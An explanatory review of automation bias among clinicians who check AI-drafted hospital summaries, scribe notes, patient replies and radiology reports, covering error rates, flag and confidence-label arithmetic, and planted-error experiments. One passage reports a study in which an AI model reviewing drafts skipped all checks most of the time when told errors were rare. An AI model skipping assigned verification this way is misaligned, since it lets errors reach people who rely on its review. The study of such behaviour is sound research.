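# Automation bias in clinicians' review of AI-written summaries and drafts, and what confidence labels, highlighting and previews do to it

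## What clinicians are asked to check in AI-written text

Hospitals and clinics now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to write summaries of hospital stays, notes of clinic visits, replies to patients' messages and radiology reports, which doctors and nurses used to write themselves. The model produces a draft, which a clinician must review before signing or sending it. This review matters because the models make mistakes, and often nobody else checks the draft before it enters the patient's record. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It can lead people to miss the machine's errors or to abandon a correct judgement of their own.

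Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, described a man in London who was invited by letter to a diabetic screening appointment although he did not have diabetes. Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health, had written a summary for his medical record that listed diabetes and suspected heart disease and gave a made-up hospital address. According to the account that Patient Safety Learning carries, he thought the letter was an administrative error until a nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through his history with him at a routine blood test the next day. The false entry was marked "generated by Annie AI" and dated from about the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis.

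AI-written summaries can also leave out things that were said. In August 2026, Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, warned about the AI note-taking tools in English hospitals and general practices, which by then numbered 27. In one case, a consultant had told a patient with migraine to ask for more of their medication, but the summary left this out, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*.

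A hallucination is a statement in the draft that the source record or conversation does not support, such as a false diagnosis of diabetes. An omission is important source content that the draft leaves out, such as a prescription. A clinician who signs a draft containing either error has over-relied on the AI, which means accepting output that is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right, for instance deleting a correct allergy because the tool got an allergy wrong last week. This becomes a concern whenever a hospital tries to make its reviewers more suspicious, because they may delete true sentences along with false ones.

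### Four kinds of draft

A hospital course summary tells the next doctor what happened during a stay. The model writes it from the chart, which includes the admission note, daily progress notes, test results, imaging reports and the opinions of consulting specialists. The reviewer is usually the physician who discharges the patient and signs the summary. In principle, that physician can compare every line with the chart, but the chart's length makes this difficult. In the discharge records that Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used in *CARE*, the source averaged about 359 sentences and the AI summary about a tenth of that.

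An ambient scribe is software that records the conversation between clinician and patient, transcribes it and writes the visit note. The clinician who saw the patient signs the note, and can check it against their own memory of the visit and against the transcript or recording if the product keeps one. But the recording is also incomplete. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, told the magazine Federal Practitioner that scribes can document only what somebody says aloud, so a finding that the physician notices during the examination but doesn't mention never reaches the note. Scribes also draw wrong inferences from what is said. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, said that a scribe recorded her patient as a vegetarian after the patient said she could try to eat more meat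 for protein.

A model drafts a reply to a patient's message from the message and usually some of the chart, and the clinician who sends the reply can check it against both. The clinician also has to judge the advice in the reply, which can agree with everything in the chart and still be bad. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) counts message drafts among the AI outputs for which the clinician has become "the final filter", and warns that people are not always effective or consistent at reviewing such output.

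Radiologists review two kinds of AI draft, which require very different checks. In the first, the model uses findings the radiologist has already written to draft the impression, the short conclusion that the referring doctor reads first. The radiologist can check this draft against the written findings, which are short. The chest X-ray findings in Bedi and colleagues' tests averaged eight sentences. In the second, the model writes the report from the image, so the radiologist has to read the scan again to check it properly.

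### Why an omission is harder to see than a hallucination

A hallucinated phrase such as "history of diabetes" appears in the draft, where a reviewer can question it and look it up. Nothing in the draft points to an omission, so to find one the reviewer has to go back to the source, or to memory, and decide whether each item there should have been included.

Biro (2025) argued in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that clinicians can recognize a wrong statement when they read it but have to recall the visit to notice a missing one, which gets harder if they see several more patients before turning to the notes. This argument is based on how memory works; the study did not measure which errors clinicians missed. Topaz added that a note with something missing still reads coherently.

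Checking for omissions also takes more reading than checking for hallucinations. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments, in each of which OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts of 25 mock primary-care consultations. Doctors then compared the 450 notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence. To find hallucinations, they checked 12,999 note sentences, about 29 per note. To find omissions, they went through 49,590 transcript sentences, about 110 per consultation, and decided whether each absent one mattered, because a summary is supposed to leave most things out. The doctors worked in pairs, used software that highlighted the closest matching sentences in the other document, and had a senior clinician to settle disagreements, none of which is available to a physician finishing notes at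 the end of a clinic.

Judgements about omissions are also less certain than those about hallucinations. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), two emergency medicine residents independently assessed each AI summary. Their first verdicts matched 93.6% of the time on hallucinations and 91.9% on omissions. Williams and colleagues attribute this small difference to the subjectivity of omissions, because clinicians differ over what belongs in a summary.

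### How often drafts contain errors

In Asgari and colleagues' study, doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of transcript sentences. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency department visits and found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries and omissions in 47%. The two hallucination rates look almost thirty-fold apart, but the first is per sentence and the second is per summary. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a wider published range for hallucinations, from 1.47% to 61.6%.

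Much of the gap arises because Asgari and colleagues counted sentences, while Williams and colleagues counted summaries with at least one error. The 1.47% represents 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes, or 0.42 per note. Of the 191, 54 came from one experiment of 25 notes, in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, so at most 36% of the notes can have contained a hallucination. That limit is much higher than most readers would take "1.47%" to mean, and it compares with 42% in the emergency study. Omissions averaged 3.8 per consultation.

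Definitions account for some of the rest. Williams and colleagues gave the model one emergency physician's note per visit, typically about 800 words, and counted anything in the summary that was not in the note as a hallucination. The notes came from a research archive that had blacked out identifying details, and sometimes clinical words too, and GPT-4 filled in the blanks. This produced fifteen hallucinations that would not occur in a working hospital. Others were follow-up instructions and standard advice on when to come back, which were often appropriate for the patient but absent from the note. Excluding these kinds of error raised the share of error-free summaries from 33% to 47%.

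The studies also measure harm differently. In the emergency summaries, an attending physician gave the errors a mean score of 0.57 on a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, and rated only three errors at 4 or above. In one of these, the model filled in missing information by giving a patient with migraine "vertigo, likely due to a stroke"; in another, the summary failed to mention that staff had activated the emergency stroke alert. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change diagnosis or management. They classed 44% of hallucinations as major, against 16.7% of omissions, and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to do harm. This is true of any single error, but omissions were so much more common that 286 of them were major, compared with 84 hallucinations. A reviewer who checked only for invented facts would therefore have missed most of the major errors.

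Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product supplied the starting prompts. Their averages combine results from good and bad set-ups. With the same underlying model, their best structured-output version produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes, while the version that began by extracting facts produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions.

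Biro's team tested two popular commercial AI scribes. They turned 11 real outpatient visits into scripts, which a medical resident and a researcher read aloud to the scribes as doctor and patient. Of the 44 drafts, 31 contained errors, with a mean of 2.9 errors per draft. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. The second product more often added irrelevant text or put text in the wrong place. A clinician who has learned to spot the errors one scribe tends to make may therefore check for the wrong ones when the hospital changes supplier.

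At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians tried an AI scribe with real patients in the summer of 2024 and assessed 356 of its drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues, in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report omissions in 18% of these drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and errors with a risk of serious harm in 5.3%. In one of the serious errors, the note included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which nobody had proposed. In another, it left out a computed tomography scan that the clinician had discussed. These rates are much lower than Biro's, perhaps partly because the study used real visits and volunteer physicians. The method may also have lowered them, because the physicians judged notes of their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, and the survey did not require them to check a transcript. Omissions that the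 physician had also forgotten would not have been counted, so the true share of drafts with omissions is probably higher than 18%.

In a study by the Veterans Health Administration, the US public health system for military veterans, Ashok Reddy and colleagues recorded five staged primary-care visits and gave the audio to 11 AI scribe tools and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. Thirty raters scored the notes on ten items, each worth up to five points, without knowing which notes came from AI. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). HealthDay (2026) reports that the widest gap was in a case of acute low back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 points and the AI notes 20.3. It also reports that the AI notes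 fell furthest behind on thoroughness, which fits with omissions being the most common error elsewhere. The Hospitalist reports that the gaps were wider when the recording had background noise or a speaker wore a mask.

This is a rating of quality rather than a count of errors, and the clinicians wrote their notes from a recording, not in a real clinic. Human notes also contain mistakes. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found about one error and four omissions in the average human-written note. In their own small comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. Their model worked from a finished transcript, while the veterans' scribes had to work from noisy audio.

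An error rate can even count products rather than notes. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that 45% of 20 approved AI scribes hallucinated in tests by Ontario's health ministry and its agency Ontario Health. This means that nine vendors' tools hallucinated at least once, but it doesn't give a rate per note. Seventeen of the 20 missed key details about mental health, according to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*.

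Once the counting method is the same throughout, what remains is the effect of the source. Bedi and colleagues ran one summarising model, Llama 3.3, on several kinds of medical text and had a stronger model, GPT-5, label the errors:

| Source text | Sentences in source | Source length relative to summary | Summary sentences hallucinated | Source sentences omitted though important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
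| Chest X-ray findings | 7.9 | 1.6 times | 6.6% | 9.3% |
| Doctor–patient conversation | 52.0 | 1.8 times | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| Hospital record, for a hospital course summary | 115.3 | 6.7 times | 6.1% | 48.6% |
| Several notes, for a discharge summary | 358.5 | 10 times | 8.5% | 61.0% |

Hallucinations vary about twofold. Omissions vary more than sixfold and rise with the amount of shortening, so they are most common in the drafts whose sources take longest to reread. The 61% omission figure amounts to about 220 "important" sentences missing from a summary of about 36 sentences, but hospital charts repeat information, so one missing fact probably counts several times. GPT-5's omission labels for the hospital course summaries matched clinicians' labels nearly as well as two clinicians' labels matched each other (0.80 against 0.85 on a score where 1 is perfect agreement).

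Most of these figures come from models that hospitals have already replaced or soon will. Both 2025 studies used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the Ontario results cover tools from the summer of 2025 at the latest. Newer models very likely make fewer errors, given that GPT-4 wrote three times as many error-free summaries as its predecessor in the emergency study. The figures are therefore a better guide to which errors to expect, and where, than to how many a hospital would find today.

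These figures also don't measure how many errors reach the record, because nearly all of them describe drafts before anyone has corrected them. The number that matters for review is the catch rate, the share of errors in a draft that the reviewer notices or corrects. Researchers often measure it with planted errors, which they put into AI output on purpose so that they know what a reviewer should have caught. Hospitals seldom know which errors their own drafts contain, but they can log the edit rate, the share of drafts, or of words in them, that clinicians change before signing. A low edit rate could mean either good drafts or careless reading.

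### What can appear around the draft

Software makers and researchers have tried to help reviewers by changing how the draft looks and how it arrives. A source label is a notice identifying who or what produced a text or suggestion, like the line about Annie in the London patient's record. A source link leads from a sentence in the draft to the part of the record or recording it came from. The preview is how the clinician first sees a draft, including when it appears and what the clinician must do to use it. A confidence label is a number, colour or phrase indicating how likely the AI output is to be right. Its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a label is well calibrated, items marked 80% are right about 80% of the time.

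A flag is a highlight that marks a sentence or passage for checking. Bedi and colleagues' system puts red flags on summary sentences that the source may not support, and blue flags on source sentences that look important and seem to be missing from the summary. The blue flags point to possible omissions, which source links and sentence-by-sentence confidence labels cannot do because they attach to sentences already in the draft.

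## Why reviewers miss errors, and when a warning can help

Psychologists and engineers studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits long before hospitals had AI-written drafts, and most of the theory rests on that older work. Kate Goddard reviewed research on automation bias in her 2012 doctoral thesis and in a journal paper with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt. She selected 74 studies from 13,821 papers. Twenty-six were about aviation and 30 were about healthcare. The healthcare studies mainly concerned software that marks suspicious areas on medical images or interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs).

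Four of the healthcare studies were similar enough to pool. In three, people read ECGs with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses checked computer-generated or handwritten orders for children's drug infusions. When the computer's output was wrong, participants who had it made errors in 54% of cases, compared with 42% for those without it. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that incorrect output increased the risk of error by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

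People evidently make many of these errors without a machine, so the share who agree with a wrong suggestion exaggerates automation bias. Goddard considered it clearer to count the cases in which someone switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. In four other studies, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, clinicians' answers went from 29% to 50% correct with the system, although 7% switched from right to wrong. A tool can therefore help on balance and still cause new errors. Counting switches seldom suits AI drafts, because clinicians don't usually write their own version first.

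### Why errors get past a reviewer

The simplest explanation is that people stop watching a machine that is usually right. In their review of experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that this complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, as they do for a physician finishing notes between patients. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They concluded that automation bias, which earlier researchers had treated as a bias in decision-making, also depends partly on attention. In the studies Goddard reviewed, complacency was a particular problem with highly but not perfectly reliable systems, and people sometimes monitored a less reliable system better. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) adds that people are least likely to catch errors at the end of a shift.

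A reviewer who checks less isn't necessarily careless. Alberdi and colleagues argued in 2009 that what looks like complacency may often come from how people make decisions under uncertainty. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which skipping a check can be reasonable. Checking all nine lines of a draft takes 27 minutes, and a missed error loses 10 hours (600 minutes), so a full check saves time on average only if more than 4.5% (27/600) of drafts contain an error. The paper tested this on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed AI drafts against company accounts. When the stated error rate was 2%, the model checked nothing three times out of four; at 5%, it checked every line 54% of the time. The test doesn't directly show how people behave. But by the same arithmetic, checking becomes less worthwhile as drafts improve, and in a hospital the clinician spends the time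 while the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed error.

Errors are also harder to find when they are rare, even for people looking for them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%. One reason, at least in some tasks, is that people who seldom find anything become quicker to answer that nothing is there.

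The effect also occurs in experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive, and they missed a much smaller share of the cancers than radiologists had in the ordinary work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) found that radiologists had detected 61% of a set of cancers in routine screening, while study radiologists detected 81% of the same cancers in a test where half the examinations showed cancer. Both studies used images. If the same holds for text, experiments that plant errors in every second draft will overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in a hospital where errors are rarer.

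Errors are far more common in AI drafts than cancers are in screening mammograms. Screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas Williams and colleagues found hallucinations in 42% of emergency summaries. Serious errors were much rarer, and correcting frequent small slips may not prepare a reviewer to find them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that one research team tried for the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets that seldom appear. Adding common targets to the search did not help people find the rare ones. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

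Seeing the draft first may change how a reviewer judges the case, even if they read every line. Anchoring is the influence of a first figure or statement on later judgement. A doctor who reads "likely viral infection" in a summary before opening the chart may give too little weight to a test result that suggests something else. AHRQ says that clinicians may also look less hard at AI output that confirms what they already suspect. It adds that they may remember a visit less well if a scribe wrote the note, because people retain information better when they have produced it themselves. Poorer memory of the visit would make omissions even harder to notice.

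Anchoring can also make clinicians reject good output. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians had held on to their own first diagnosis and dismissed correct suggestions, but they did not test this.

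The explanation most specific to language models is that fluent prose seems correct. A model can write an invented diagnosis in the same assured style as a real one, so the wording doesn't alert the reader to the error. Sánchez considers this effect plausible but searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found no study that had tested it directly.

Sánchez also suggests that AI advice helps most when it is easy to check. A radiologist can inspect the spot that software has marked on an image, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Some statements in summaries are easy to check and others are hard. A reviewer can look up a drug dose in seconds, but may have to read the whole chart to confirm "no history of heart disease".

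Very little of this theory has been tested on AI-written clinical text. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 140 studies of people working with AI, of which 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation and only 11 documentation and other administrative work. The evidence on reliability comes largely from cockpits and other monitoring tasks, and the evidence on rarity from visual search. Sánchez reports one trial with AI-written text, although the text was diagnostic advice, not a draft for the record. In it, 44 physicians reasoned less accurately when researchers had deliberately put errors into a language model's suggestions. Inattention, anchoring and fluent wording could each have produced that result.

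All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The trial had no untrained group, so training may still have reduced the harm. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, while Goddard found mixed results for training and for holding people accountable. She also found that people were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was prominent on the screen. They relied on a system more appropriately when it gave an updated confidence level with each piece of advice or supplied information instead of a command.

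### When flags raise the catch rate

Flagging one passage can change how carefully someone reads the rest. Goddard cites a 2006 study by Dixon that separates compliance, how people respond when a system signals a problem, from reliance, how they behave when it signals that there is none. A reviewer who complies with flags will catch more of the flagged errors, but will catch fewer of the others if they also assume that unflagged text is safe.

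*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured the second effect in ten readers from the English breast screening programme. The readers assessed 60 mammogram cases without AI, then again six weeks later with AI software that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cancer cases that the software missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This drop of about 6% probably doesn't explain the whole fall in detection. Some readers may have seen the cancer and taken the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless.

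The overall effect of flags depends on how many errors they cover. If flags cover a share *s* of errors, and reviewers catch a share *f* of flagged errors and *u* of unflagged errors, then:

overall catch rate = *s·f* + (1 − *s*)*·u*

Suppose an unaided reviewer catches 50% of errors. With flags, the reviewer catches 70% of flagged errors but only 30% of unflagged ones. (All these numbers are invented.) If the flags cover 85% of errors, the overall rate is 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30, or 64%. If they cover half, it is 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.30, or 50%, the same as without flags. If they cover less than half, the reviewer catches fewer errors than without flags, because the additional errors missed in unflagged text outnumber the additional errors caught in flagged text.

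The break-even coverage is (*b* − *u*)/(*f* − *u*), where *b* is the unaided catch rate, *f* is the catch rate for flagged errors, and *u* is the catch rate for unflagged errors. Here it is (50 − 30)/(70 − 30), or one half. In the table, *b* stays at 50% and *f* at 70%, while *u* varies.

| Share of errors flagged | Overall rate if reviewer catches 50% of unflagged errors | If 40% | If 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
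| 25% | 55% | 47.5% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 85% | 67% | 65.5% | 64% |

Flags help at any coverage if the reviewer still reads unmarked text as carefully as before. Reading it less carefully matters most when coverage is low, which is likely if the software looks for only one type of error. In Asgari and colleagues' notes, software that flagged all 84 major hallucinations but none of the 286 major omissions would cover 23% of the major errors. With the invented catch rates above, the reviewer would catch 39% of the major errors, down from 50%.

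The break-even formula assumes that flagged and unflagged errors are equally easy to catch unaided. If the software mostly flags obvious mistakes, the flags add less, because reviewers would have caught many of those mistakes anyway. A hospital also can't tell whether flags help by looking only at flagged errors. Reviewers could catch 70% of those, up from 50%, while catching the same number of errors overall or fewer, because they missed more of the unflagged ones.

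Studies of image reading have found both lower and higher cancer detection with AI support. In the 2024 reader study, radiologists with AI support missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it, so sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. They also raised fewer false alarms, correctly clearing 86% of cancer-free examinations, up from 67%. A Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez describes, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 5.0 with the standard reading by two radiologists. The trial took place in real screening, whereas half the examinations in the reader study showed cancer.

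### Why most flags are false alarms when errors are rare

High coverage usually brings more false alarms, which quickly outnumber the true ones when errors are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software checks 100 summaries of 40 sentences each and that 1% of the 4,000 sentences are wrong. The software flags 85% of the wrong sentences and 5% of the correct ones, which amounts to 34 wrong sentences and 198 correct ones. Only 15% of the flags point to an error, although the software classifies about 95% of all sentences correctly.

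As drafts improve, a smaller share of the software's flags are right. If only 0.1% of sentences are wrong, the same software raises between three and four true flags and about 200 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. If 10% of sentences are wrong, 65% of its flags are right. For half the flags to be right at the original 1% error rate, the software could mistakenly flag no more than about one in 116 correct sentences.

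Hospitals have seen this with alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Sánchez cites a study that evaluated the Epic Sepsis Model, software then in use at hundreds of US hospitals, on 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised no alarm in 83% of stays without sepsis, yet about 88% of its alerts were false. The reported figures imply that sepsis occurred in only about 7% of stays, so even a modest rate of false alarms in the other stays produced far more false alerts than true ones. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, so a clinician who took the lack of an alert as reassurance would have missed many of them.

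People learn from repeated false alarms that responding is usually a waste of time. Strong and colleagues found studies in which frequent false alarms increased the burden of review and disrupted the task. Goddard cites one estimate that performance degrades, or people stop using a system, once its reliability drops below about 70%. That figure comes from research on automation in general and isn't a threshold for flags on text. Compliance matters even when flags cover most errors. If flags cover 85% of errors but reviewers come to catch only 45% of the flagged ones, and still 30% of the rest, the formula gives an overall catch rate of 43%, which is worse than with no flags.

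False alarms don't always mislead the reader. Taib's readers correctly dismissed more of the cancer-free cases that the software had wrongly marked than they had when reading alone, and their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Their fixations on these cases were slightly shorter, which the researchers interpreted as "a quicker, more superficial review" (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). A reviewer who dismisses flags on text just as quickly could dismiss a correct one. In other settings, people act on false alarms. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study in which wrong alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall. In a draft, the equivalent would be a clinician deleting a true sentence because it was flagged.

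Developers can make the software flag only the most likely errors, but it will then miss more of them. Suppose a stricter setting on the invented detector cuts the share of correct sentences flagged by mistake from 5% to 1%, and the share of errors flagged from 85% to 50%. If 1% of sentences contain errors, it raises 20 true flags and about 40 false ones, so about a third of flags are right, up from 15%. If reviewers respond exactly as before, catching 70% of flagged errors and 30% of the others, the overall catch rate drops from 64% to 50%, and the flags no longer help. If reviewers trust the rarer flags more and catch 90% of flagged errors, the overall rate is 60%, still slightly below the 64% under the looser setting when reviewers heeded its flags.

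## Experiments with planted errors

The catch rates in the examples above are invented. Researchers have measured actual catch rates in experiments by planting errors or choosing cases that the AI got wrong. Only a few of these experiments have used the kind of draft that hospitals file. Most have tested advice, such as a suggested diagnosis for a written case or a suggested reading of an image, so their results are only indirect evidence of how clinicians review summaries and notes.

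### Draft reports and replies to patients

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one board-certified radiologist and two residents wrote reports on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started half the reports from the usual template, which describes a normal chest, and half from a draft that GPT-4 had written by working the original radiologist's findings into the template. In half the cases, the researchers also had GPT-4 add one to three errors, such as inventing a finding or omitting a real one.

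With drafts, the median time per report fell 24%, from 573 to 435 seconds. An experienced radiologist then checked the 59 usable reports for clinically significant errors and found a mean of 0.27 per report with drafts and 0.38 with the template. Neither this difference nor the one between the template and the drafts with planted errors was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence of safety, because the means amount to only about 8 serious errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. A rough calculation from those counts, treating every report as independent, gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in serious errors that runs from a 70% reduction to a 75% increase. Only about 15 of the reports began as drafts with planted errors. Even if readers had fully corrected all 15, the true share of such drafts in which they miss errors could be as high as 18%. *Counting the Bandages* gives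 a rule of thumb that it takes about 300 checks in a row without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1%.

More scans would narrow these ranges, but three readers would still be too few to tell us much about radiologists in general. If one radiologist in ten signed drafts without checking them, a random sample of three would include no such person 73% of the time. These three readers also differed widely. One cut their median time from 678 to 356 seconds, while another's fell only from 904 to 879 and their mean time rose. The first reader may have worked efficiently or skipped part of the scan, and the error counts are too small to show which.

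The study also doesn't show what share of the planted errors readers caught, because the final count combines planted errors that survived with mistakes the readers made themselves. The template used for comparison can lead to errors too, since a reader who overlooks a mass leaves the words "No consolidation or mass" in the report. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the drafts, whether right or wrong, which may have drawn attention to invented findings but could not have drawn it to missing ones. Acosta and three colleagues worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, a company one of them had co-founded. They called the study a pilot and asked for a larger trial with real AI drafts.

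A newer experiment does give catch rates for text, although people rather than AI wrote it. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, planted 64 errors in 50 of 100 Chinese emergency radiology reports and asked 12 radiologists to proofread them. The errors included confusion of left and right, wrong units, and missing words that turned "no fracture" into "fracture". Two residents found 51.6% and 53.1% of the errors, while the senior and attending radiologists in the same comparison found between 68.8% and 93.8%. The two residents did worse on critical omissions. One found a quarter of them and the other found half.

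These readers had several advantages over a clinician reviewing an AI draft. They knew their job was to find errors, half the reports contained one, and they could find the errors in the text without opening the scan. Checking a hospital summary against a long chart is harder, so trainees who catch half the errors in a proofreading test would probably catch fewer in a summary. But AI drafts contain different mistakes from typed reports, so the share caught could be higher or lower.

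The main experiment on replies to patients used the model's own errors. In 2024, Shan Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a question for the doctor. Six radiation oncologists answered the questions themselves, and later edited answers that GPT-4 had written. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written the drafts, and in 31% of cases they believed a person had. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital system where Chen's team worked, the edited replies were closer in length and content to the AI drafts than to the doctors' own replies.

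The doctors' edited replies may have resembled GPT-4's drafts because the doctors anchored on them. The doctors may also have used good judgement, since they often kept explanations of the disease or treatment that their own shorter replies had lacked. The team judged that 7.1% of the drafts could put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and that 0.6% carried a risk of death. Most often, the draft failed to tell the patient to seek medical care urgently. Similarity to the draft is a poor measure of whether doctors catch dangerous errors, because a doctor could make such a reply safe by adding one sentence and leave the rest unchanged.

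### Wrong advice on diagnosis and treatment

The trial of 44 AI-trained physicians mentioned earlier used text from a language model and had a proper control group. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited doctors in Pakistan and gave each six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For 22 of them, the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor was in graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

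Doctors given sound suggestions scored 84.9%, and those given suggestions with errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages understate the effect of wrong suggestions, because half the cases in the second group came with sound advice. If doctors in that group scored 84.9% on the sound cases, as the other group did, they must have averaged about 62% on the flawed ones. Using the suggestions was also voluntary, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Because the rest didn't see the errors, the effect on doctors who read the flawed suggestions was probably larger still.

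Nobody in the trial worked without AI. According to its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, both groups were assigned ChatGPT-4o. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from good suggestions raising the first group's scores above what the doctors could manage alone. The trial shows that sound advice led to better reasoning than flawed advice, but not how far flawed advice lowered doctors' performance below their unaided level. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also used six cases, but to test a warning.

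*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) includes the missing comparison between clinicians working with and without AI, for decisions about treatment. When the AI was wrong, clinicians decided correctly 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time with the AI. Accuracy fell from 62% to 52% among physicians and from 66% to 48% among advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. All these figures have wide ranges of uncertainty. Clinicians got 38% of these cases wrong without the AI, and the error rate was 12 percentage points higher with it. The rise in Goddard's pooled studies was the same size, though that may be a coincidence.

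A 2023 mammography experiment produced much larger and better-known figures. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers made up a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the readers believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

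Sánchez reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Experience reduced the drop from 60 points to 37, but RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* warned that wrong advice could impair radiologists at every level of expertise.

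As in the ChatGPT trial, these drops are differences between results with right advice and results with wrong advice. They don't show how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms with no suggestion. The boundaries between BI-RADS categories are also unclear, so a radiologist who is unsure between two neighbouring ratings may reasonably defer to a second opinion. A false diagnosis in a summary is different, because the chart often contains the fact that would refute it.

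### Clinicians who keep their own answer

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found far less deference. They recruited 223 dermatologists, mostly through the German professional association, and showed each one images of 24 skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", then saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and made it wrong on five of the 24 lesions.

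When the dermatologists were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 85.6% of the time (487 of 569 cases). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 10% of the time (139 of 1,384).

The first figure does not by itself show vigilance, because a dermatologist who ignored the AI completely would score 100% on it. A better test is whether the dermatologists could tell good advice from bad, and they barely could. They gave up right answers after wrong advice in 14.4% of cases, slightly more often than they gave up wrong answers after right advice. The AI still helped a little overall, because it was usually right and so had more chances to correct an error than to cause one. It led to 139 corrections and 82 new errors. Average accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, while copying the AI every time would have given 79%. In 1,245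 cases, the dermatologist kept a wrong answer although the AI had the right one.

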